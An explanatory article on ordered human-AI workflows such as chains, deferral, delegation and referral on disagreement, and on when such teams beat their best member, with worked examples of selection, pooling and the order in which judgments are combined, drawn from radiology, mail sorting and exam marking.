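# Ordered workflows and referral among experts, assistants and AI systems

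## What kinds of workflow join experts, assistants and AI systems?

In an ordered workflow, people and AI systems assess the same case in a set sequence, and a rule turns their judgments into one decision. Referral means passing a case from one of them to another, usually because whoever holds it cannot or should not settle it alone. Hospitals, post offices and exam boards use these arrangements, as do people who let a program book their appointments. Medicine has the most evidence about them, so the first example is a head scan.

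At the University Hospital of Poitiers in France, a resident (a radiologist still in training), a senior radiologist and a commercial AI program checked injured patients' CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes that scans took between August 2023 and January 2024. During the day and evening, both radiologists received the program's result at the same time. The resident drafted a report, the senior radiologist validated it, and the final version went out immediately. After midnight, the resident drafted the report without the program's result. The senior radiologist checked the draft the next morning, with the program's result available.

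So the hospital had the same three parties at noon and at 3 a.m., but what each person knew when forming a judgment depended on the hour. Other routes are possible. The program could clear the scans it scores as plainly normal and leave the rest to people, the resident could run it only on scans that look doubtful, or the senior radiologist could skip every scan on which the resident and the program agree. Mabit and colleagues also raise the idea of sending the program's results straight to emergency doctors to flag patients at risk.

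### The terms

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) provides terms for comparing such routes. An *agent* is a person or an AI system that makes a prediction about a case, such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding". A *role* is the agent's job in the workflow. In Poitiers, the senior radiologist is the expert, the resident is the assistant, and the program is the AI. A *configuration* is the ordered list of roles. The night route is (assistant, AI, expert). The day route is only roughly (AI, assistant, expert), because the senior radiologist also sees the program's result and the list has a single slot for the program.

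A *protocol* specifies how one judgment affects another, which a configuration leaves open. It sets the order of the roles, which judgments to combine first, and the rule for combining them. A *local rule* is the rule for a single step, which combines two judgments into one.

Two families of local rule matter most. One is the *selector*, which returns one of its two inputs unchanged. "Always take the senior's reading" is a selector. So is "report bleeding if either party reports it", which returns the larger input if 1 means bleeding and 0 means none. A selector can return the resident's reading on one scan and the program's on the next.

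*Pooling* combines the inputs instead. Suppose the expert puts the chance of bleeding at 90% and the program's estimate is 60%. Linear pooling with weight α on the expert gives α × 0.9 + (1 − α) × 0.6, which is 75% at equal weights. Logit pooling averages the log odds rather than the probabilities. The expert's odds are 9 to 1 and the program's are 1.5 to 1, so at equal weights the pooled odds are about 3.7 to 1, or 79%.

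*Loss* is a number that expresses how wrong a prediction was on a case, once someone knows the truth. The simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Squared loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the truth, so if the patient did have a bleed (truth = 1), a prediction of 75% has a loss of 0.0625 and a prediction of 60% has a loss of 0.16. Averaging the loss over all cases gives a score for any agent or whole workflow, so researchers can check whether a workflow outperforms its own members, which they call complementarity.

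### Five forms

Five forms recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in who gets to look at what.

| Form | Assesses every case | Assesses only some cases | Has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Every member | Nobody | The person who signs, or the final local rule |
| Deferral by the AI | The AI | The person | The AI on the cases it keeps, the person on the rest |
| Delegation by the person | The person, at least long enough to decide who should do it | The AI | The AI on what it receives, unless the person keeps a right of approval |
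| Referral on disagreement | The first person and the AI | The second person | The first person and the AI where they agree, the second person elsewhere |
| Parallel person-AI pairs | Both people, each with an AI | Nobody | The rule that merges the two outputs, or whoever applies it |

Night work in a hospital is an ordinary example of a chain without AI. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at Nottingham University Hospitals in England, a resident's provisional report guides the patient's care overnight and a consultant reviews it the following morning. Adding an AI system to those two people makes six orders possible. Ferrario lists (expert, assistant, AI), (assistant, AI, expert) and (expert, AI, assistant) as different workflows.

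*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* lists radiologists' terms for the AI system's place in the workflow. A *second reader* is used after the radiologist has read the images unaided. A *concurrent reader* supplies results during the reading. A *first reader* picks out candidate findings for the radiologist to review. This last arrangement comes close to deferral if the radiologist looks only at those candidates.

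An AI system can come last in a workflow without making the final decision. In GEMINI, a breast screening study published as *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram. Less experienced readers were paired with experienced ones, and a third person decided when the two disagreed. None of them could see the AI system's results. The AI system came after them and could not itself recall a woman for further tests. If it flagged a mammogram that the readers had cleared, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious regions marked and decided whether to recall the woman.

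The United States Postal Service uses deferral by AI to deal with bad handwriting. Its machines try to read the address on every item and can read about 99% of them, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). Each day, about 2.3 million images of illegible addresses go to a center in Salt Lake City, where more than 730 employees work out where the mail should go. The employees never see an address that a machine has misread with high confidence, so they cannot correct it.

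*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a clinical counterpart, CoDoC. One model makes a prediction from a medical image and attaches a confidence score. A separate program uses that score to choose between relying on the prediction and handing the case to a clinician. (Researchers can also train a model to make this choice, which they call learning to defer.) *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) sorts several breast-screening variants by how much the AI may decide alone. In "gate-keeper" triage, the AI clears the lowest-risk mammograms and people read the rest. In "decision-referral" triage, it also recalls the highest-risk women by itself, so people read only the mammograms in between.

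In delegation, the person hands the task to the AI system. Appointment scheduling and translation are typical tasks, which respondents quoted in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often wanted an AI system simply to carry out. People can also choose whether to delegate task by task. In the experiment reported in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), participants could work through an interface by hand or ask an assistant to do the task for them. Many people want to hand over the work but keep the decision. One respondent in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* wanted the AI to act autonomously but still wanted to "approve and review major changes". Delegation then becomes a two-step workflow in which the AI does the work and the person checks the important parts.

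Authors do not use "deferral" and "delegation" consistently. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* calls CoDoC a delegation system, although in CoDoC the software passes the case to a human. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) uses "delegation" for both directions and "co-delegation" when a team does both. The useful distinction is who chooses the cases. In deferral, a machine or a rule attached to it picks the cases that a person will see, while in delegation the person picks the cases that the machine will get and so needs some sense of what the machine is good at.

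Some exam marking uses referral on disagreement. In one scheme for the essays of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, a human rater and a scoring program each mark the essay. If the two marks are close, the human mark stands. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay and the exam board averages the two human marks. The program's mark determines only whether there is a second reading and is not part of the score. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining the human and machine marks directly, which would be pooling.

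*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a version for decisions with two options. A person and an AI system judge the case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Because there are only two options, the decision is always what a majority vote of all three would give. Berger and colleagues contrast this with the common arrangement in which the AI advises and a single person accepts or rejects its recommendation. They also suggest having senior staff break the ties, since only disputed cases reach that step.

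Breast screening programs in which two people normally read each mammogram can adopt the same idea. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a workflow in which the AI counts as the second reader if it agrees with the first human reader, and a second person reads the mammogram if it doesn't. In a more cautious version, the AI counts as the second reader only if it and the first reader both decide not to recall the woman. In both versions a person reads every mammogram, which deferral does not guarantee.

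Two estate agents who value the same house, each consulting a pricing model, work as parallel person-AI pairs if their office quotes the average of their two figures. Ferrario writes this configuration as (user, AI, AI, user) and allows the two AI entries to be copies or variants of one system. Something close to this happened in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that Sossavi and colleagues include in their review. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk score, and both could see the AI's marks. Because the marks came from a single system, one misplaced mark could mislead both radiologists. MASAI also mixed forms of workflow, since the AI's score determined which mammograms got two readers.

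*Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier taxonomy that divides the field differently. It separates "AI-first" assistance, where the prediction appears before the person decides, from "AI-follow" assistance, where the person makes an initial judgment before seeing the prediction. Both are chains, with the steps in a different order. The taxonomy also has a category for help that the person requests and one for delegation in either direction. It has no separate category for referral on disagreement or for parallel pairs, which would probably fall under "other patterns", along with additional agents and aggregated judgments.

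### Reading a protocol tree

A *protocol tree* is a diagram of a protocol in which judgments come together two at a time until one output remains. Brackets carry the same information in a single line. Here are the two possible trees for the configuration (expert, assistant, AI):

```
((expert, assistant), AI)          (expert, (assistant, AI))

         output                             output
         /    \                             /    \
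        •      AI                     expert      •
      /   \                                     /   \
 expert   assistant                     assistant    AI
```

The steps run from the innermost brackets outward, or from the bottom of the diagram up. In ((expert, assistant), AI), the expert and the assistant first form a joint judgment, and a second step combines it with the AI's prediction. In (expert, (assistant, AI)), the assistant works with the AI first, and the expert enters only at the final step. Each dot, and the output at the top, marks a step where a local rule combines two judgments into one. The rule can differ between steps. For instance, the assistant and the AI might pool their estimates, while the expert's step is a selector that either accepts the result or replaces it.

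List order and bracketing are separate. In (expert, (assistant, AI)), the expert is listed first but enters last, after the assistant and AI are combined. List order matters when a rule treats its two inputs differently, as "return the left-hand input" does. Three roles can be listed in six orders, each with two bracketings, which gives twelve possible trees even before a local rule is chosen. With four agents, each order has five bracketings, one of which gives the parallel pairs above, ((user, AI), (AI, user)).

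Ferrario acknowledges that joining judgments strictly two at a time is a simplification. The senior radiologist in Poitiers who opens a night scan the next morning weighs the resident's draft and the program's result together, but a tree has to put one before the other.

Deferral fits the trees less easily, because the formalism assumes that every agent makes a prediction on every case. Ferrario lists expert-assistant-AI configurations and "deferred referral structures" among the sequential workflows that trees can cover, but does not model deferral separately, and treats research on which expert should receive a case as related work. A deferral rule could still appear in a tree as a selector that returns the AI's answer on some cases and the person's on others, but only if somebody had recorded the person's answer on every case. A hospital can get that record by having radiologists read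 a full set of old scans. The Postal Service has no such record for its daily mail, because its staff in Salt Lake City see only the envelopes that the machines can't read.

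## When does a workflow do better than its members?

Suppose a doctor and a program each assess the same hundred scans, and a researcher wants to know whether a workflow built from the two does better than they do. The researcher can compare the workflow's average loss with the lower of their two average losses, which is the *best-member benchmark*. Or the researcher can compare it with the *case-by-case benchmark*, which is the average loss from using the better of the two predictions on each scan. The case-by-case benchmark requires hindsight, because nobody can tell which prediction was better until the correct answer is known.

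In symbols, let ℓᵢⱼ be the loss of member j on case i, for n cases:

```
best-member benchmark      B = minⱼ ( (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢⱼ )
case-by-case benchmark     C = (1/n) Σᵢ ( minⱼ ℓᵢⱼ )
```

W is the workflow's average loss. The workflow achieves complementarity against benchmark B or C when W is lower than that benchmark, and the gain is B − W or C − W. Most researchers use B. Ferrario uses C and considers it the better standard when errors on individual cases matter.

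C is the stricter benchmark. On every case, the lowest loss in the team is no higher than any given member's loss, so C, the average of these lowest losses, is no higher than that member's average loss. This is true of the best member too, so C ≤ B. The two benchmarks are equal only if a single member has the lowest loss on every case.

Ferrario illustrates the difference with two cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average loss |
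|---|---|---|---|
| Member X | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Member Y | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Workflow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower of the two members' losses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The workflow's loss is 1 lower than the best member's and 1 higher than the case-by-case benchmark. Such losses can easily arise, for example when two estate agents, X and Y, value two houses. Suppose X is exactly right about the first house and two units off on the second, and Y is the reverse. If their office quotes the average of their figures, it is one unit off on both houses. Squaring all these errors gives the losses in the table.

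### What selection can and cannot achieve

No workflow made only of selectors beats the case-by-case benchmark. Each step up the protocol tree passes on one member's prediction unchanged, so the final output on each case is a prediction that some member made, and its loss is at least the lowest loss in the team. Averaging over the cases gives W ≥ C. Ferrario's proof holds for any task, any loss and members of any skill.

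Deferral rules act as selectors, so the theorem covers them too, but they can still beat the best member. In the two-case example, a rule that gives each case to the member who gets it right has a loss of 0, which is 2 less than the best member's and no better than the case-by-case benchmark. Real rules fall short of this perfect selection by amounts that researchers have measured. The theorem assumes that people answer a referred case as they would have answered it alone. A radiologist who sees the AI's marks, or has more time because the AI has handled half the cases, may answer differently, and then the limit no longer applies.

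On yes-or-no questions, any rule that accepts unanimous answers is a selector, because its final answer always matches at least one member's. The hybrid confirmation tree is one example. To beat the case-by-case benchmark, a workflow would have to overturn unanimous answers, and correct more cases that way than it got wrong when at least one member was right.

Whether a workflow beats its best member depends on how many errors its members correct and how many they introduce. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort yes-or-no cases by whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. If the workflow accepts unanimous answers, it beats the AI exactly when the person corrects the AI more often than they wrongly overrule it. If a doctor corrects six of the AI's errors but overrules eight of its correct answers, the workflow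 makes two more errors than the AI alone. For the workflow to beat the person as well, the AI must correct more of the person's errors than it introduces.

When there are more than two possible answers, people and AI systems can also reach an answer that neither had at the start. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumor and an AI whose output is "no cancer". If the radiologist looks at the regions that drove the AI's output and considers them alongside the patient's history, the joint diagnosis may be a benign tumor.

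Hemmer and colleagues give a worked example with 25 cases. The AI alone gets 13 wrong, the person alone gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. The best-member benchmark is therefore 13 errors, and the case-by-case benchmark is 5. They call the gap of 8 the *inherent potential*, since the team could avoid those errors by picking the right member each time. They call the remaining 5 the *collaborative potential*, because only a new answer could help there. The team makes 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone and 4 more than perfect selection would leave. It corrects 3 of the 8 errors and 3 of the 5, but gets 2 cases wrong that the AI had right.

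### Which benchmark is fair?

Ferrario recommends the case-by-case benchmark for diagnosis, triage, court decisions and the monitoring of safety-critical models, where a mistake on one case matters in itself. In the two-case table, the workflow did worse than an available prediction on both cases, but this can't be seen from the best-member benchmark. Ferrario accepts the best-member benchmark for lower-stakes or large-scale work where the realistic alternative is a single member and average performance is what matters.

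Feasibility matters as well as the stakes. A hospital can have the program or the senior radiologist read every scan, so using the best member alone is a real alternative to the workflow, but nobody can carry out perfect selection. A workflow whose loss lies between C (perfect selection) and B (the best member) is therefore worth having even in a hospital, at least on grounds of accuracy. The gap between its loss and C shows how much better use the hospital could make of the judgments it already collects.

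Adding a member can lower the case-by-case benchmark, C, but never raise it, even if the new member is useless. Suppose a team takes on one member who answers "bleeding" on every scan and another who always answers "no bleeding". On every scan, one of them is right, so C falls to zero and no workflow can beat it, although the team has learned nothing about any patient. The distance to C is therefore a poor way to compare workflows with different numbers of members.

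### Pooling probabilities

Pooling combines its members' answers rather than selecting one, so it can do better than any of them when the answers are quantities such as prices. If a house is worth 300,000, an estate agent values it at 330,000 and a program estimates 280,000, the average of 305,000 is closer than either. One estimate is too high and the other too low, so the errors partly cancel.

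Ferrario works out the best fixed weight for this kind of pooling under squared loss. Write hᵢ for the person's predictions, aᵢ for the AI's and yᵢ for the true values. The best weight on the person is

```
α = Σᵢ (hᵢ − aᵢ)(yᵢ − aᵢ) / Σᵢ (hᵢ − aᵢ)²
```

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. For the single house, α is 50 × 20 / 50² = 0.4, which yields exactly 300. If α lies strictly between 0 and 1, the pooled predictions beat the best member, and they may beat the case-by-case benchmark too. Otherwise the best the team can do with this method is to use one member's predictions throughout.

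When members give probabilities for a yes-or-no question, their errors can't cancel, because the truth is 0 or 1 and every estimate errs on the same side of it. Ferrario proves that if every local rule keeps its output between its two inputs, as linear and logit pooling do, the workflow never beats the best of its members' predictions on any case, so W ≥ C. Under such rules, the workflow's final probability lies between the lowest and highest that any member gave. If the true answer is yes, the member with the highest probability has the lowest loss, and the workflow can't go above that probability. If the answer is no, the same argument applies to the lowest probability.

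The only requirement on the loss is that it never increases when the true answer is given more probability. Squared loss and log loss both meet this requirement. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Under log loss, the result also holds for questions with more than two answers if the rule keeps each answer's probability between the input probabilities for that answer.

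Pooling can still beat the best member without contradicting the theorem. Suppose two patients both have a bleed. One doctor gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, another gives 0.3 and 0.9, and the pool gives 0.6 for each. Under squared loss, each doctor's average loss is 0.25 and the pool's is 0.16.

To do better than the case-by-case benchmark, a rule has to produce outputs outside the interval between its inputs. Ferrario's example is *amplified log-odds pooling*, which is logit pooling with the mean log odds multiplied by a number greater than 1. For inputs of 0.6 and 0.7, the log odds are 0.405 and 0.847, with a mean of 0.626. Doubling the mean gives 1.253, a probability of about 0.78. For two equally weighted members, this is the same as multiplying their odds, 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5. Under probability theory, that calculation is correct if yes and no were equally likely at the outset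 and the two members drew on independent evidence.

The log losses show what the extra confidence buys and what it costs:

| | Probability of yes | Loss if the answer is yes | Loss if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member X | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Member Y | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Amplified pool | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The pool beats the better member by 0.11 if the answer is yes, but if the answer is no, it does worse than both members and trails the better one by 0.59. Over many cases like this, the pool beats the case-by-case benchmark only if the answer is yes at least 85% of the time. It needs only 74% to beat Y, the best single member over these cases. With independent evidence and even starting odds, the answer would be yes 78% of the time, so amplification would beat Y but not the case-by-case benchmark.

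Ferrario also tested the rule on simulated pairs of predictors. The rule was more likely to do better overall when it moved a larger share of predictions beyond both inputs toward the correct answer. A few confident mistakes could still outweigh many small gains, because log loss has no upper limit. Amplification makes no difference to someone who only needs a yes or a no, because if both members are above 50%, so is the pool, with or without the doubling.

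### Who is better at what

Selection and pooling can both reach the best-member benchmark, but whether a team does so depends on how its members' strengths are spread over the cases. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into kinds, such as sharp and blurred images, and the person and the algorithm each have a fixed average loss on each kind. They assume that the combined loss on each kind lies between these two losses. The combined loss is therefore a weighted average of the two, with a weight w on the person that can vary between kinds.

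Let H and A be the overall average losses of the person and the algorithm, with the algorithm the better of the two, and let h and a be their losses on a given kind of case. Averaging over all cases gives

```
W = A + (H − A) × (average of w) − Cov(w, a − h)
```

The middle term is the loss from giving any weight to the weaker member. The covariance is positive if the person's weight is higher on the kinds of case where the algorithm does comparatively badly. The team achieves complementarity exactly when the covariance exceeds this loss.

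Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who grade how severe a disease is. Unaided doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common kinds.

| Doctors' losses on the two kinds | Algorithm's losses | Weight on the doctors | Price | Covariance | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.125 | −0.160 | 0.79 |
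| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.53 |
| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.45 |

Doctors who trust their own judgment on the wrong records do worse with the algorithm than without it. If they trust themselves on the right records, they do better than they would alone, but still worse than the algorithm alone. The team does better than either one alone only when doctors trust themselves on the right records and the losses differ more sharply between the two kinds of record.

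Complementarity is impossible in this model if the losses are the same on every kind of case, or if one member is at least as good as the other on all of them. An algorithm that is better on every kind of case can improve a doctor's results but cannot be improved by the doctor. Complementarity is still possible when both members do worse on the same kind of record. In another of the paper's examples, the doctors' losses are 1.48 on one kind and 0.02 on the other, the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, and the combined loss is again 0.45.

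The model also rules out complementarity when w is constant. The two estate agents' office could achieve it while always averaging their figures half and half because w applies to losses, not to predictions. In the two-case table, the workflow's loss of 1 is a quarter of the way from 0 to 4 on both houses, so the weight on Y's loss was 0.25 on the house where Y did worse and 0.75 on the other. Because squared loss gives large errors extra weight, the loss from an even average of predictions is closer to the better member's loss than to the worse one's.

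In this model, a team that achieves complementarity always does worse than the unaided person on some kind of case. If the team did better on every kind, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on all of them, and complementarity would be impossible. In the last row of the table, the doctors' loss falls from 1.15 to 0.44 on one kind of record and rises from 0.35 to 0.46 on the other. If the kinds of record correspond to groups of patients, the team serves one group better and the other worse than the doctors did alone.

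### Why knowing one's own accuracy is not enough

Choosing weights from the members' stated confidence can make a team less accurate than its worst member, even when that confidence is accurate. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that every member is *calibrated*, so that when a member gives a probability of 75%, the answer is yes in 75% of those cases. A strategy is any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident member. For every strategy except essentially always following the same member, there is some set of cases on which it makes more errors than the worst member.

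Here is a set of 18 scans, built by the method of their proof, on which averaging fails:

| Scans | Truth | Doctor's probability of bleeding | Program's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No bleeding | 75% | 33% | 54% |
| 6 | Bleeding | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| 1 | Bleeding | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | No bleeding | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| 6 | Bleeding | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| 1 | Bleeding | 33% | 100% | 67% |

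Both members are calibrated. The doctor gives 75% on eight scans, six of which show bleeding, and 33% on the other three, one of which does. The program's numbers are the same, but it gives 33% on three different scans. If a probability above 50% counts as a yes, each makes three errors. Their average makes four, because it is just above 50% on all four scans without bleeding.

The theorem leaves one exception. A team can safely follow a calibrated member who is completely certain, so it can let one member decide every case unless another is certain. In this example, if the doctor decides unless the program's probability is 100%, the errors fall from three to two. A probability of 95% is not enough in general, because it may be accurate on average but far off in the cases where the other member disagrees.

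A workflow can do much better with a record of past cases that shows both members' probabilities and the truth. In the table, there is never bleeding when one member gives 75% and the other gives 33%, and there is always bleeding otherwise. Anyone with such a record could notice this and make no errors. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either data on how the members' predictions and the outcomes vary together, or members whose errors are independent. Independence is hard to ensure when a person and an AI look at the same scan, so they consider the data more promising. Their theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions judged by the number of errors. Under squared loss, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst member.

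### Where useful differences come from

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between people and AI systems to two sources. *Information asymmetry* means one side has facts the other lacks, as when a doctor has talked to the patient. *Capability asymmetry* means both have the same facts but process them differently. They tested each source in an online experiment in which people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final one.

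In the experiment on information, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI used each house's address, size, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Half the participants had the same data, and the rest also saw a photograph of the house. In the experiment on capability, 144 participants identified objects in 15 distorted pictures with one of two AI systems. Both systems made four errors on these pictures, but the researchers had trained one to do well on pictures that people find hard.

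| Condition | People alone | AI alone | Together | Case-by-case benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, no photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 | $120,085 |
| House prices, with photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 | $101,110 |
| Pictures, ordinary AI | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Pictures, AI trained to complement people | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 1.9% |

The house-price figures are average errors in dollars, and the others are error rates. People and AI together beat the best member in all four conditions, although without the photograph the margin was too small to rule out chance. None of the four teams reached the case-by-case benchmark. Participants captured 45% of the inherent potential with the photograph and 34% without it. In the picture task, the share rose from 58% to 89% when the AI's strengths complemented the participants'.

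The picture result probably overstates the method's benefit. The researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the two systems had equal error rates and made different mistakes. On the full set of test pictures, the AI trained to complement people was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. Training a system to complement people may make it less accurate on its own, and the experiment did not test whether teams would still do better with such a system despite that loss.

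### How often do teams beat their best member?

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. Most of the experiments used older, non-generative AI. The combinations did better than people alone but, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that combining helped more when people were better than the AI to begin with, and that people often lowered performance when the AI was better. The combinations did worse than their better member on decisions, but the average difference was positive for creative work such as producing text or images.

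Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier synthesis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. The October 2026 edition covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier synthesis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). So more capable AI has not, on average, produced teams that beat their best member.

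That negative figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never measured how the AI did by itself. Such experiments can show that AI helps people, but not whether the people add anything. The results also vary widely between studies, so many teams may achieve complementarity even though the average is below zero. The analysis covers peer-reviewed papers in English, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. These results use the best-member benchmark, and the same teams could only do worse against the stricter case-by-case benchmark.

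Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the work of Donahue and colleagues, but Vaccaro and colleagues call their comparisons of study types exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people using a much more accurate AI may stop making the corrections the team would need to outperform it. Teams could still do better than either the people or the AI alone despite some over-reliance on the AI, as long as the people and the AI tended to make different errors.

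### Is complementarity the right goal?

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) doubt that complementarity should be the standard for judging human-AI teams. Measuring it requires knowing the correct answer, so a doctor looking at a scan tonight cannot tell whether the team is achieving complementarity on it. Ordinary accuracy has the same limitation, but complementarity is harder to measure because somebody must also record what the person and the AI would each have answered alone. A result from last year may also stop being valid when the software changes or the staff learn. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán would therefore treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, along with validation, training and monitoring.

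The measure is also relative to how well the members perform alone. If two members misread 40% and 42% of scans and their workflow misreads 38%, the workflow achieves complementarity, but no hospital should use it. A workflow that follows an AI that makes no errors fails the test, even though it makes no errors either, because it can't improve on the AI. Results can also be good on average but worse for some groups of patients.

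Finally, complementarity takes no account of cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting it:

```
net gain = (B − W) − λ × cost
```

Here λ is the smallest improvement an institution will accept for each unit of resources used, such as an hour of staff time. Suppose that, per thousand scans, a workflow avoids two more errors than its best member would and takes 60 extra hours of staff time. If a hospital expects at least one avoided error for every 20 hours, λ is 0.05. At that rate, 60 hours should avoid at least three errors, so the net gain is 2 − 3 = −1. The paper gives the example of a forensic laboratory that compares voices on recorded calls. The examiner and the software usually agree, and combining them adds little accuracy. Each extra round of checking has to stand up in court and takes time the examiner could spend on the next case, which delays investigations and hearings.

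## Does it matter whose judgments are combined first?

Suppose an expert values a house at $1.2 million, an assistant at $1.1 million and an AI system at $700,000. If their office averages two of these figures and then averages the result with the third, the order can change the final figure by up to $125,000. Choosing different weights can cancel that effect completely. The order therefore matters mainly when habit or policy fixes the weights, or when people see one another's figures before giving their own. Ferrario works this out for numerical predictions combined by linear pooling, which is weighted averaging.

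### One person and one AI

It helps to start with one person, one AI and two houses:

| | House 1 | House 2 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 10 | |
| Person | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| AI | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Best blend | 9.88 | 10.58 | 0.35 |

A blend with weight α on the person moves a fraction α of the way from the AI's figure to the person's, which gives aᵢ + α(hᵢ − aᵢ). Its total squared error is

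```
Aα² + 2Bα + C,   where   A = Σᵢ (hᵢ − aᵢ)²
                         B = Σᵢ (hᵢ − aᵢ)(aᵢ − yᵢ)
                         C = Σᵢ (aᵢ − yᵢ)²
```

A measures how far the two disagree, and C is the AI's own total squared error. B compares the direction of the disagreement with the direction of the AI's errors. The expression is a parabola in α, and its lowest point is at α = −B/A, the best weight given earlier. The total squared error there is C − B²/A. For the two houses, A = 5² + 1² = 26, B = 5 × (−3) + 1 × 0 = −15 and C = 9. The best weight on the person is therefore 15/26, or about 0.58, and the total squared error falls from 9 to 9 − 225/26, or about 0.35.

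Blending helps only if B is negative, which means that the person's judgment differs from the AI's in the direction of the true value. If the AI's price is too low and the person's is even lower, giving the person's price any weight makes the result worse.

The disagreement also has to be large enough. If the AI's price is 7, the person's is 9 and the house is worth 10, the formula gives a weight of 1.5, which would put the combined price above the person's. The best available weight is then 1, so the office should use the person's price.

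An equivalent test uses only the two sets of errors. The best blend beats both members exactly when the sum of the products of their errors is lower than either member's total squared error. For the two houses, that sum is 2 × (−3) + 1 × 0 = −6, which is below both 5 and 9. If each member's errors average zero, the test becomes a limit on the correlation between them, which must be lower than the smaller typical error divided by the larger. If a person's errors are typically twice the size of the AI's, the best blend of their judgments still beats the AI alone when the correlation is below 0.5.

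Adding a person's judgment to a model's sometimes doesn't improve it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models predicted how business ventures would fare. Combining the best human with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, brought no gain over the model alone, and neither did any other human-model pairing the researchers tried. They scored rankings rather than squared errors, so the formula above doesn't strictly apply. They also combined the judgments only afterwards, so people and models never discussed a venture together.

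### Two trees for three members

With the assistant included, either the AI's figure or the expert's can enter last. Here are the two trees with equal weights at every step, for a house worth 10:

| Tree | Expert's final weight | Assistant's | AI's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI last: ((expert, assistant), AI) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9.25 |
| Expert last: (expert, (assistant, AI)) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 10.5 |

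If an office always splits the difference between the current combined judgment and the next member's, the last member's judgment gets half the final weight because no later step dilutes it. The last member therefore has the most influence, but may not be the most accurate.

For other weights, let p be the expert's weight at the step where the expert enters, and 1 − q the AI's weight at the step where the AI enters. If e, s and a are the figures of the expert, the assistant and the AI, the results are

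```
AI last:       L = q [p·e + (1 − p)·s] + (1 − q)·a
Expert last:   R = p·e + (1 − p) [q·s + (1 − q)·a]

Difference:    L − R = p(1 − q)(a − e)
```

The assistant's final weight is (1 − p)q in both trees, so the assistant's judgment doesn't affect the difference between the results. Changing the tree only moves a share p(1 − q) of the final weight between the expert and the AI. With equal weights that share is a quarter, and the AI's figure is 5 below the expert's, so the results differ by 1.25.

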